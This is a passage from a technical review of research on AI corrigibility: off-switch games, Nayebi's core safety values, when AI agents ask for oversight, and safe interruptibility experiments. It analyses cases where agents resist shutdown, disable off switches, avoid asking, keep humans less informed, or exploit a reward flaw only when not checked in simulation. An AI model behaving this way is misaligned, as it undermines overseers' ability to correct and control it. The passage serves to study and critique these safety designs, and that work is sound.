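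Garber and colleagues use an earlier theorem on games with common interests to show that giving either player more accurate observations never lowers the best achievable payoff. But the payoff also depends on who holds the information. In another of their examples, two hidden digits are each 1 or 2, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one digit and the AI sees the other, the best average payoff is 0.75. If the human sees only whether the digits differ and the AI sees nothing, the best average is 1, although the two have less information between them.

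Restricting what the AI sees can backfire as well. Here an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a codebase, at the risk of adding new ones. The user knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI sees how many bugs there are:

| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can distinguish all three levels fixes the bugs without asking when there are many, since both kinds of user benefit, and asks otherwise. When asked, novices accept and experts decline, so the AI makes every good fix and no bad ones, and earns an average of 11/6. An AI that cannot tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. If it always asks, it earns only 3/2, because experts decline help even with many bugs. If it acts without asking at both of those levels, it earns 5/3. The less informed AI therefore asks at one level out of three,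 while the better informed AI asks at two.

Messages have a similar effect when there are too few of them. The next table adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. The figures for script 3 are slightly different because always waiting would tie for best under the original ones. The user sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
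|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| System 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| System 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| System 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the assistant always waits, the user approves only on system 4, and the average is 30/12. If the assistant can send one of two messages with its question, it does best to use them to tell the user whether the script is 1 or 2, where a mistake is serious, and to run script 3 without asking. The average is then 39/12. With three messages, it can identify every script, so it can go back to always waiting, and the average is 43/12. In the original version, the third script can be made arbitrarily common, so a single extra message can take the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

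In general, if the AI can convey its whole observation to the human, always waiting is optimal for it. This is not guaranteed if it can convey only part of its observation, and people rarely have time to read everything an AI has read.

Limiting what the human can tell the AI may also make the AI wait less often, but the example that proves this is less worrying because the AI never acts on its own. Without the human's message, it switches itself off in several cases where it used to ask or act.

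All these reversals have the same cause. For each column of a payoff table, the AI can run the action in every row, run it in none, or leave the decision to the human. She cannot see the column, so without messages she has to approve the same rows in every column that the AI leaves to her. The players can therefore run the action in only certain combinations of cells. In the three-version example, acting everywhere except in the −5 cell is ideal or close to ideal, but it becomes possible only when the user can tell 1.0 from 1.1. New information makes more combinations possible, and the best of the new ones may require the AI to wait for the human more often or less often.

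### What a question tells the user

Waiting also conveys information. In the file example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the question that the script was written for version 2.0. If she is on 1.0, she then refuses because she is certain the script would crash, whereas before she refused only because the odds were poor. Each question is more informative because the assistant asks about fewer things.

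To see how much depends on this signal, Garber and colleagues also analysed a human who ignores it and decides only from what she sees herself. The assumption is fairly realistic, since experiments on games without prior coordination suggest that people usually reason only one or two steps ahead about each other. It also simplifies computation, because an AI can quickly work out its best response to such a human. Deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff, by contrast, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

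A better-informed human can still get less deference, and so can a human with a less informed AI, because in the three-version and bug examples the user makes the same choices whether or not she draws inferences from the question. But giving the user more information is no longer guaranteed to help. Suppose there are three equally likely situations. In the first, the action is worth +1 with either script. In the second, it is worth +2 with script A and −3 with script B. In the third, it is worth −4 with either. If she can tell all three apart, she approves only in the first, and the average is 1/3. If she cannot tell the first two apart, she approves in both, the AI asks only about script A and drops script B, and the average rises to 1/2. A user who understood that a question always meant script A would get 1/2 with the fuller information too. If the user doesn't understand this, the AI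 has a reason to keep her less informed, which is a small instance of tampering with what the human sees.

The signal also affects how alarming the main result is. Overman and Bayati describe it as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. That is true of the model, but like the original game, it treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move. Suppose instead that in the file example the switch still works after the script starts, and stopping the script in time undoes any effect. A user on version 2.0 who sees a script start without a question can infer that it was written for 1.0, and she stops it. This avoids the loss of 1 and raises the average from 1.75 to 2, so an assistant with such a user should leave the switch alone. A user who draws no inferences would stop every script on version 1.0, including the good ones, and the average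 would fall to 1. The assistant gains by disabling the switch only with this second user. The example is therefore good evidence that an AI may have reason not to ask, but weaker evidence that it has reason to resist an order.

Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown could be bad for the human even when it maximises her payoff function, because that function may leave out part of what she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

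### Rewarding deference directly

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds to these results by making deference a goal in its own right. The starting point is a list of five conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The AI should shut down when told to, not prevent people from using the switch, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi gives the AI five separate objectives, in order of priority:

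1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals is, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task: the ordinary payoff, which lies between −B and B.

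The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Three further conditions keep the weights far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh the safety objectives:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the size of the mildest low-impact penalty

In the file example, B is 5. If c is 1, the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Running a 1.0 script immediately still gains 1.5 on the task compared with waiting, but it now loses 46 on deference, so the assistant waits.

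The one-round theorem states that under these conditions every optimal policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, and has as little impact as possible, and only then pursues the task. The result holds whatever each side observes and however unreliable the human is, so the reversals described above disappear. It holds because the design makes the reward for waiting larger than the value of anything else. The theorem does not revive the original game's argument that the AI defers because it can learn from the human, since here the AI defers because it is directly rewarded for waiting.

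In the file example, always asking earns only 1 if the assistant says nothing else. Nayebi's version of the game also lets the AI send messages. If the assistant truthfully tells the user which version the script suits, and the message has no side effects, the user has both facts and the average is 2. The reward for waiting makes the assistant defer, and the message recovers the value that would be lost if it deferred silently.

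Nayebi argues for separate objectives by proving that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a class where the AI can permanently replace its reward with a larger one. A weighted sum of the objectives is also a single reward, so the proof would seem to apply to it too if the AI could take such an action. The later theorems assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds, which rules out this action.

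An AI that always defers may still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and an inattentive overseer approves everything. The AI asks, gets approval, and takes the more harmful option. It can't drop the action instead, because switching itself off counts against it as much as acting without asking. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses whenever her information suggests shutdown would be better, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. The first assumption requires much of the human rationality that the deference theorem did not need.

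### Learning errors, many rounds and modified agents

A trained AI would have to learn the five objectives and would pursue them imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The bound is

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where the Δs measure how comfortably the weights satisfy the three conditions, ε_ctrl is the shortfall in planning, and ε_model is the error in the learned score. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1, so a combined error of 0.03 allows a failure probability of up to 7 percent. That is a small error for a score that can range from −64 to 40, though wider gaps between the weights would help. The abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but ε_model in the theorem is the largest error over every possible history. Learned models are often accurate on average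 and badly wrong in rare, unfamiliar cases, and one such case is enough to break the assumption.

Benavoli and colleagues found a related difficulty in learning priorities from human comparisons. When the right choice depends on whether the human wants to shut the AI down, a single learned score can reflect whichever case is more common in the data, even if the human answers rationally. They propose giving shutdown strict priority, which avoids this problem.

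The extension to many rounds is much weaker. Correcting one bad move may change all later rewards, so each margin Δ must exceed the largest effect those changes could have, 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Nayebi calculates that adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3. The required order of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin Δ₃ is at most α₄, while M is more than 4.5α₄, since α₂ and α₃ each exceed α₄ and α₁ exceeds 1.5α₄. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. Such an AI values a reward two rounds ahead at less than 1 percent of the same reward today. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not work out the theorem for that case.

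If learning and planning are perfect, the bound on failure is zero for any number of rounds. Otherwise the bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. At γ = 0.09 this factor is about 17,000 for five rounds and 2.8 billion for ten, so the bound soon exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Two other parts of the theorem have similar problems. One concerns a meter, running from 0 to 1, that tracks gradual loss of human control. The bound on the probability that the meter passes 0.9 within 100 rounds is 99.6 percent. The other guarantees that the human benefits overall, but only if the worst expected task payoff in any safe round is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, every safe round would have to earn B, and even then the formula allows no error.

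The guarantees also assume that the objectives stay in place and that every agent the AI creates inherits them. Nayebi considers what people could verify if an attacker rewrote the objectives, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof builds an agent that misbehaves exactly when a chosen program halts, so an algorithm that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

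A verifier can feasibly check a fixed number of steps by running the agent repeatedly in simulation. But the test in the proof passes an agent if its estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaved in one run out of a thousand would almost certainly pass, although the formal definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

Nayebi now describes the framework more modestly. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Nayebi called it the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility and suggested ways to measure each objective in existing language models. By November, the revised abstract described it as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The February 2026 version adds that the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models, and leaves methods for learning the five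 objectives to future work.

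## When an AI should ask for oversight, in one round and in many

An AI that asks about everything can take up more of people's time than its work saves. Tong, and separately Overman and Bayati, therefore assign a penalty to each question and work out when an AI should ask. Only Tong's model includes private information, and only Overman and Bayati's includes changing states.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

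In both models, a trained system whose behaviour nobody can alter proposes an action, and a layer around it handles the checking. The AI either plays, which means going ahead, or asks. At the same moment, the human chooses to trust or to oversee. She has influence in only one of the four combinations:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
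| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human keeps, replaces or stops the action |

The human cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical, and to isolate the AI's own reasons for asking. Asking has a cost of c_ask, and oversight has a cost of c_ov. In Tong's model, the human incurs c_ov only when the AI has asked, but in Overman and Bayati's main version, the human also incurs it when ready to oversee an AI that then plays.

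### The warehouse robot

Tong illustrates the problem with a robot arm that proposes a fast, long-reach grasp of an item on the top shelf of a loaded rack. Its sensors tell it whether a shelf bracket is sound or broken. The operator on the floor cannot see this, but she knows how much she values each outcome:

| Outcome | Probability, sound bracket | Probability, broken bracket | Value to the operator |
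|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent faster, no incident | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Normal pick, rack unstable later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Item dropped | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Stack topples | 0 | 0.70 | −1,000 |
| Average value of the grasp | +430 | −840 | |

The robot does not know the operator's values. It assigns probability b = 0.5 to the values in the table and the remaining probability to values under which she would never prefer a shutdown to the grasp. The operator believes the bracket is broken with probability q = 0.30. A question costs 100 and oversight is free.

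Suppose first that both know the robot asks only about broken brackets. A question then tells the operator that the bracket is broken, and if her values are the ones in the table, she stops the grasp and avoids a loss of 840. Asking therefore gains b × 840 − 100 on average, which is positive when b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. With a cost for oversight, the threshold is

b* = c_ask / (840 − c_ov)

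At b = 0.5, asking gains 320 whenever the bracket is broken. The average gain over all rounds is 0.30 × 320 = 96. The operator's belief q affects only how often the rule is useful, not the threshold, because the robot has already seen the bracket.

Now suppose the operator doesn't read a request as a warning. She judges the grasp by her own belief, which gives 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she trusts the robot. She would oversee only if (1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 were below −c_ov, which means q would have to exceed

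q* = (430 + c_ov) / (430 + 840)

When oversight carries no penalty, this is about 0.34, just above her 0.30. Asking would incur a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so the robot plays and the stack probably topples.

The same thing happens whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34. The robot knows that the grasp is harmful, and asking would be worthwhile if the operator understood the question. But she wouldn't intervene, so the robot never asks. Making questions free doesn't help, because she still wouldn't act on them. Greater harm shrinks the region where this happens. If the average loss were 8,400, she would oversee once q passed 0.05, although rarer hazards would still get through.

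Asking every time doesn't solve the problem either, because a request would then carry no information about the bracket. Even an operator who draws the right inferences would expect +49 and approve, and the team would lose 100 per round compared with never asking. Tong proposes designing the interface so that requests are rare enough, or well enough understood, to work as warnings.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This suggests that a prompt by itself is a weak warning, though it doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company notes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

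The warehouse failure also depends on the robot having only two moves. In the original off-switch game, the AI could drop an action by itself. If this robot could do the same, it would compare 0 with the average value of the grasp on a broken bracket, which is half of −840 plus half of whatever the other kind of operator would gain. If that operator gains less than 840, dropping the grasp is better than playing. The example therefore supports letting an oversight layer withhold actions, as well as making its questions credible.

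### What the operator learns over many rounds

When the game repeats, the operator sees the result of each grasp and revises q. In the warehouse, 90 percent of grasps with a broken bracket end with a dropped item or a toppled stack, and neither happens with a sound bracket. The remaining outcome, a normal pick with instability later, is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one, so seeing it raises q from 0.30 to 0.46. If the bracket is broken, any of these outcomes puts q above 0.34 after one round, and the operator will oversee the next time the robot asks. She learns this from one harmful grasp, worth −840 on average.

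She learns more slowly when the results are less clear. Tong measures belief in log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Let L be the distance from her current log-odds to the log-odds of q*, let η be the average rise in her log-odds per round when the hazard is real, and let M be the largest rise that a single result can cause. The expected number of rounds before she would oversee is between L/η and (L + M)/η. These bounds require every result to be possible both with and without the hazard, so they don't apply to the warehouse.

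Suppose instead that each job either causes an incident, worth −11,000, or goes normally, worth +1,700. Incidents occur in 20 percent of jobs if the robot's method is hazardous and 10 percent if it isn't. The average job is still worth −840 with a hazardous method and +430 otherwise, so the thresholds stay the same, but η is only 0.044. An operator who starts at q = 0.30 needs between 4 and 20 rounds on average. One who starts at 0.05 needs between 51 and 67, and loses at least 43,000 in the meantime.

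This kind of learning works because Tong draws the hidden fact once and keeps it fixed. If each rack had its own bracket, independently broken with probability 0.30, the operator could not learn from past accidents whether the next rack's bracket was broken. She would become very sure that 30 percent of brackets are broken, which is below q*, so she would keep trusting the robot indefinitely. A coding agent that finds a different bug in each project is closer to this second case.

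The robot could also teach her by asking. Tong analyses a fixed policy in which it asks in every round if the hazard is real and never otherwise. The operator understands this rule but reacts one round late, so the first harmful action still goes ahead. From the second round on, she refuses if her values are the ones in the table. With discount factor γ, the gain over never asking is

(b × γ × (840 − c_ov) − c_ask) / (1 − γ)

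The question reduces the payoff by c_ask in every round, while the benefit starts one round later and is therefore discounted by an extra factor of γ. The policy is worthwhile when b exceeds b*/γ. In the warehouse with γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.13, and at b = 0.5 the gain is 2,780.

Tong compares this policy only with never asking, a weak baseline. In the warehouse, whether or not the robot asks about the first grasp, the operator learns enough from it. A robot that plays once and asks from the second round on does 100 better than one that asks from the start. Signalling is more valuable when results are hard to interpret. For the operator who starts at 0.05, signalling replaces at least 51 harmful rounds with one. But it works only if the operator already knows what a request means. Someone who treats requests as uninformative wouldn't revise her belief in the next round either.

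A shutdown in this model lasts only one round, so under the fixed policy the operator repeatedly refuses the same proposal, with a loss of 100 each time. Besides the POMDP version, Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds.

### When the first mistake is final

An AI can learn from its mistakes only if they are recoverable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an AI whose mistakes may be irreparable. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the AI tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Small risks accumulate quickly. A 1 percent risk per round leaves a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 rounds without a catastrophe.

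The AI can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the fraction of rounds in which the AI asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor can both approach zero.

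*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea behind an algorithm for deciding when to ask a mentor for help. The AI acts by itself if the current state is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise it asks. It learns only from the mentor's answers, not from any harm its actions cause.

Here the mentor knows what is safe and the AI doesn't, which is the reverse of Tong's example. Even so, the result limits how reassuring repeated rounds can be. The one-round failure corrects itself only if the hazard persists, the operator can see its effects, and everyone can withstand the harm she learns from.

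### Adding changing states

Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game is a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. A shutdown in this game is permanent.

Their first theorem applies when this is a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's expected total reward V equals the change in Φ. It follows that

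V_AI = Φ + U_AI, where U_AI depends only on the human's policy

V_H = Φ + U_H, where U_H depends only on the AI's policy

The theorem also needs the ask-burden assumption that U_H doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

By the theorem, then, if the AI gains by switching from ask to play in one state while the human's policy stays the same, the human does not lose. U_AI doesn't change when the human's policy is fixed, so any gain for the AI equals the rise in Φ. The human's total changes by that same rise plus the change in U_H, which can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

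This guarantee is limited because the potential condition is hard to meet when an AI's goals differ from ours. A single decision shows why. Suppose the AI plays and the human trusts at first, and then they change their choices one at a time. The AI asks, the human oversees, the AI plays again, and the human trusts again. The potential must return to its starting value, so the gains and losses of the player who moves at each step must add up to zero. The penalties for asking and overseeing cancel out, so the human's correction must be worth the same to her as to the AI.

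Suppose a correction would be worth +10 to the human and −2 to the AI, and the human oversees half the time. By not asking, the AI gains 1 on average and the human loses 5. The theorem doesn't cover this case because no potential exists. Even in a single round, the condition already requires the AI to value corrections exactly as the human does, which is most of what an alignment guarantee is supposed to establish.

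Potentials are harder to find when the state can change. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this definition, gives an example with two states. One player receives 2 in the first state and the other receives 2 in the second, whatever either does there. The players have no conflict within a state, but they compete over which state comes next, and the game has no potential. One of the paper's sufficient conditions for a potential requires that actions don't affect which state comes next, which an oversight game with lasting consequences cannot satisfy.

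The simplest way to guarantee a potential is to give both players the same reward. Φ is then their common value, U_AI and U_H are zero, and the theorem reduces to the fact that whatever benefits one player benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also propose a version with different rewards, in which oversight always means shutdown and the human values the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. But they assume that a potential exists when they prove the ask-burden assumption for this version, and in a single round it exists only if the human and the AI value the action equally.

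Under relaxed conditions, where each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, a switch from ask to play that benefits the AI can lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is useful when κ is tiny or the players care little about the future.

### A safe equilibrium and an unsafe one

The second theorem assumes a shared reward made up of penalties for every unsafe action, for asking and for overseeing. If at least one joint policy is completely safe, then a safe policy with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, as long as players consider only changes that keep it safe. Most of this follows from the definitions. Safe policies incur only the penalties for asking and overseeing, so no player can increase the shared reward by moving from the policy that minimizes them to another safe policy.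 Overman and Bayati add that if each correction sacrifices at most ε of the original task's value, the total sacrifice is at most ε/(1 − γ).

The theorem doesn't show how the players would reach this equilibrium, and the game has another, unsafe one in which the AI always plays and the human always trusts. Neither player has a reason to change alone, because asking a human who always trusts, or overseeing an AI that always plays, lowers the payoff without changing what happens. The players can get stuck there even though they share every goal and see the same facts. In the warehouse, by contrast, the operator's mistaken belief kept the robot from asking.

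Leonardos and colleagues prove that when each player in a potential game keeps adjusting its own policy to raise its own reward, the players reach an approximate equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether ordinary learners reach the safe equilibrium.

### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

In Overman and Bayati's gridworld, the original route crosses three patches of lava. The penalty is 50 for entering lava, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 for every step. When the AI asks and the human oversees, the system takes a random action that avoids lava. In test runs during training, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 of the 5,000 training iterations. The 15 percent was measured early in training, when the AI was already asking and the human overseeing about half the time. Without oversight, the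 original route always enters lava. Over the whole of training, the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 percent to 28 percent.

When the players had different costs, 0.05 for the AI's questions and 0.5 for the human's oversight, violations still fell to zero. The AI asked at about 40 percent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 percent. The relaxed theorem does little to explain this success, because with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 its bound on the human's loss is 200, equal to four lava penalties.

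The tool-use experiment is closer to real deployments. ToolEmu is a benchmark of tasks in which an AI assistant receives incomplete instructions and could do harm by guessing. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 converted ToolEmu's scenarios into small decision processes, each with about ten states, about two of them risky. If the AI plays in a risky state, or the human trusts, harm follows with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95 and carries a penalty of 18 to 50. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the next step is always safe. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3.

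In one scenario, a user wants an assistant to unlock the front door for everyone invited to a party by email. The assistant might misread the guest list, and the user has not said when access should end. Overman and Bayati calculated the expected reward of three strategies by hand:

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | −32 |
| Always ask and oversee | About −18 |
| Ask and oversee only in the two risky states | About +21 as published; between +10 and +13 with full costs |

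The published figure of +21 subtracts 6 for interaction, but it should subtract 12 because there are two joint interventions. It also leaves out the 30 percent chance that the first check ends the task early. Correcting both errors gives the lower range, and selective oversight still comes out well ahead. These figures are the only baselines for the tool-use task, and no trained model used either extreme strategy.

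Overman and Bayati trained the two language models, one as the AI and one as the human, in ten separate runs. Average reward on the 30 test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. In risky states the AI asked 99.4 percent of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 percent of the time. In safe states the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 percent.

According to the abstract, the framework reduces safety violations, but the paper gives no violation rate for this task. The action rates imply that it was low. The share of risky states in which at least one player failed to intervene was at most 0.8 percent, so harm should have followed in less than 1 percent of risky states, compared with at least 70 percent without oversight.

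### What the experiments test

The tool-use experiment doesn't test whether the first theorem's conditions hold. Both models receive the same reward, which guarantees that a potential function exists and that the ask-burden assumption holds. It also means that the AI could not gain by avoiding oversight at the human's expense.

The experiment tests whether two learners avoid the unsafe equilibrium, but it starts them from a favourable point. The prompts tell the AI to ask when a task is ambiguous or risky, and tell the simulated human to oversee in similar circumstances. Before training took effect, both intervened in about 85 percent of risky states. At the second risky step of the party scenario, playing has an expected penalty of 30 and asking has a penalty of 3, so the AI benefits from asking whenever the human oversees more than about 10 percent of the time. Training from 85 percent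 therefore pushes both players towards more oversight. A test of whether they can avoid the unsafe equilibrium would need to start with a human who almost never oversees, because training would then push the AI away from asking.

The experiment also tests less of the many-round theory than its design suggests. The training method scores each choice by the reward at that step relative to the batch average and ignores later rewards, as one would when training a contextual bandit. This works here because the penalty for a risky choice arrives immediately, but the experiment provides no evidence about harms that emerge several steps later.

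The experiment also has no private information, because both models read the same description, including the detail that makes the situation risky (for example, "no end time"). To reproduce Tong's problem, the experimenters would have to hide that detail from the simulated human and see whether it learned to treat the AI's request as a warning.

Finally, Overman and Bayati's model applies the same penalty to every question and assumes the answers stay equally good, however many the AI asks. Yet the plain-language summary of the conference version motivates the work with the worry that a human who is asked too often will stop giving useful responses. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, excessive requests are themselves a safety problem, so a good system must limit how many it sends. In the warehouse, with b = 0.5, the robot does better not to ask at all if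 the operator heeds its warnings less than 24 percent of the time.

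## Shutdown and interruption in trained agents

People may also stop an agent that has not requested oversight, for example by halting a robot mid-task. If the agent is still learning, these interruptions become part of its experience and can change what it learns.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which its owner cares about more, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from this experience will stay inside and sort boxes, even though the interruptions weren't meant to discourage deliveries. In another setting, a robot with the same bias could learn to disable its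 off switch.

Their solution begins with how to model an interruption. The world stays as it was, and the overseer temporarily replaces the agent's actions with others. Let I(s) be the overseer's wish to interrupt in state s, from 0 to 1, and let θ be the probability that the agent responds. The probability that it takes action a is then

θI(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one the overseer imposes. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if π becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task, even though the agent learned it under interruptions and θ rises towards 1. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the result as a policy that would gather rewards optimally if no interruption ever occurred again. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. In the off-switch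 game, the AI defers because the human's decision tells it something about her interests, but a safely interruptible agent draws no conclusion from being stopped.

Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. When the agent takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

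- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all available actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to the second. The best action in the second state also earns 1, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while always staying is worth 1.8.

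Suppose the overseer often interrupts in the second state. Q-learning records the reward of 0 for the forced action and doesn't change its estimate for the good action. When it next updates the value of moving to the second state, it uses the highest estimate there, regardless of which action the overseer just forced. Interruptions therefore affect how often Q-learning updates each estimate but not the value that the estimate approaches, so it eventually learns that moving is worth 2.

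Sarsa uses the imposed action in its update target, so the values it learns include the effect of interruptions. If the overseer interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75 while staying is still worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

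The proof for Q-learning requires bounded rewards and a finite set of states, each reachable from every other. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while acting at random less and less frequently.

This last condition limits the overseer, because an agent that someone always stops in a certain state never learns what its other actions there would do. The off switch must therefore sometimes fail at first. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, after n visits to a state the agent explores with probability c/√n and ignores an interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, it ignores 10 percent of interruptions after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000. A smaller c′ makes the switch more reliable but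 slows learning.

The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown, because an agent cannot reach any other state from "off". Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. They extend a weaker form of the result to an ideal agent that no real computer could run. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, are easy to make safe in this sense.

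### Deep agents in small gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction on two neural-network agents. Each agent must cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. Its route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. An agent that never uses the button averages less than −25 points, because half its episodes end at −100. An agent that uses it always reaches the goal.

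Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, ignored the button, while A2C, a policy-search method, learned to press it. The theory predicts this result, but getting it required a small change to the code. The original program recorded the action Rainbow proposed, and Rainbow had to learn from the action the interruption imposed instead. Without the change, it would have learned that its proposed move got it nowhere, when the interruption was the cause. Leike and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the experiment is better evidence of what these algorithms tend to learn than of how reliably they learn it.

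They attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is wrong. "Virtual Sarsa", which makes the same repair as Orseau and Armstrong's version, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. An algorithm's response to interruption depends instead on which equations it satisfies once it has finished learning. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both reach the solution for a world in which nobody modifies the agent's actions. Standard Sarsa takes account of modifications to later actions but not to the current one. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that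 score best, take account of everything that affects the score.

Langlois and Everitt compared the four algorithms in three environments. One was the off-switch grid. In another, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. In the third, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. A supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act for real. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The environment reverses the agent's first choice 10 percent of the time. The last column gives each learned policy's average reward.

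| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

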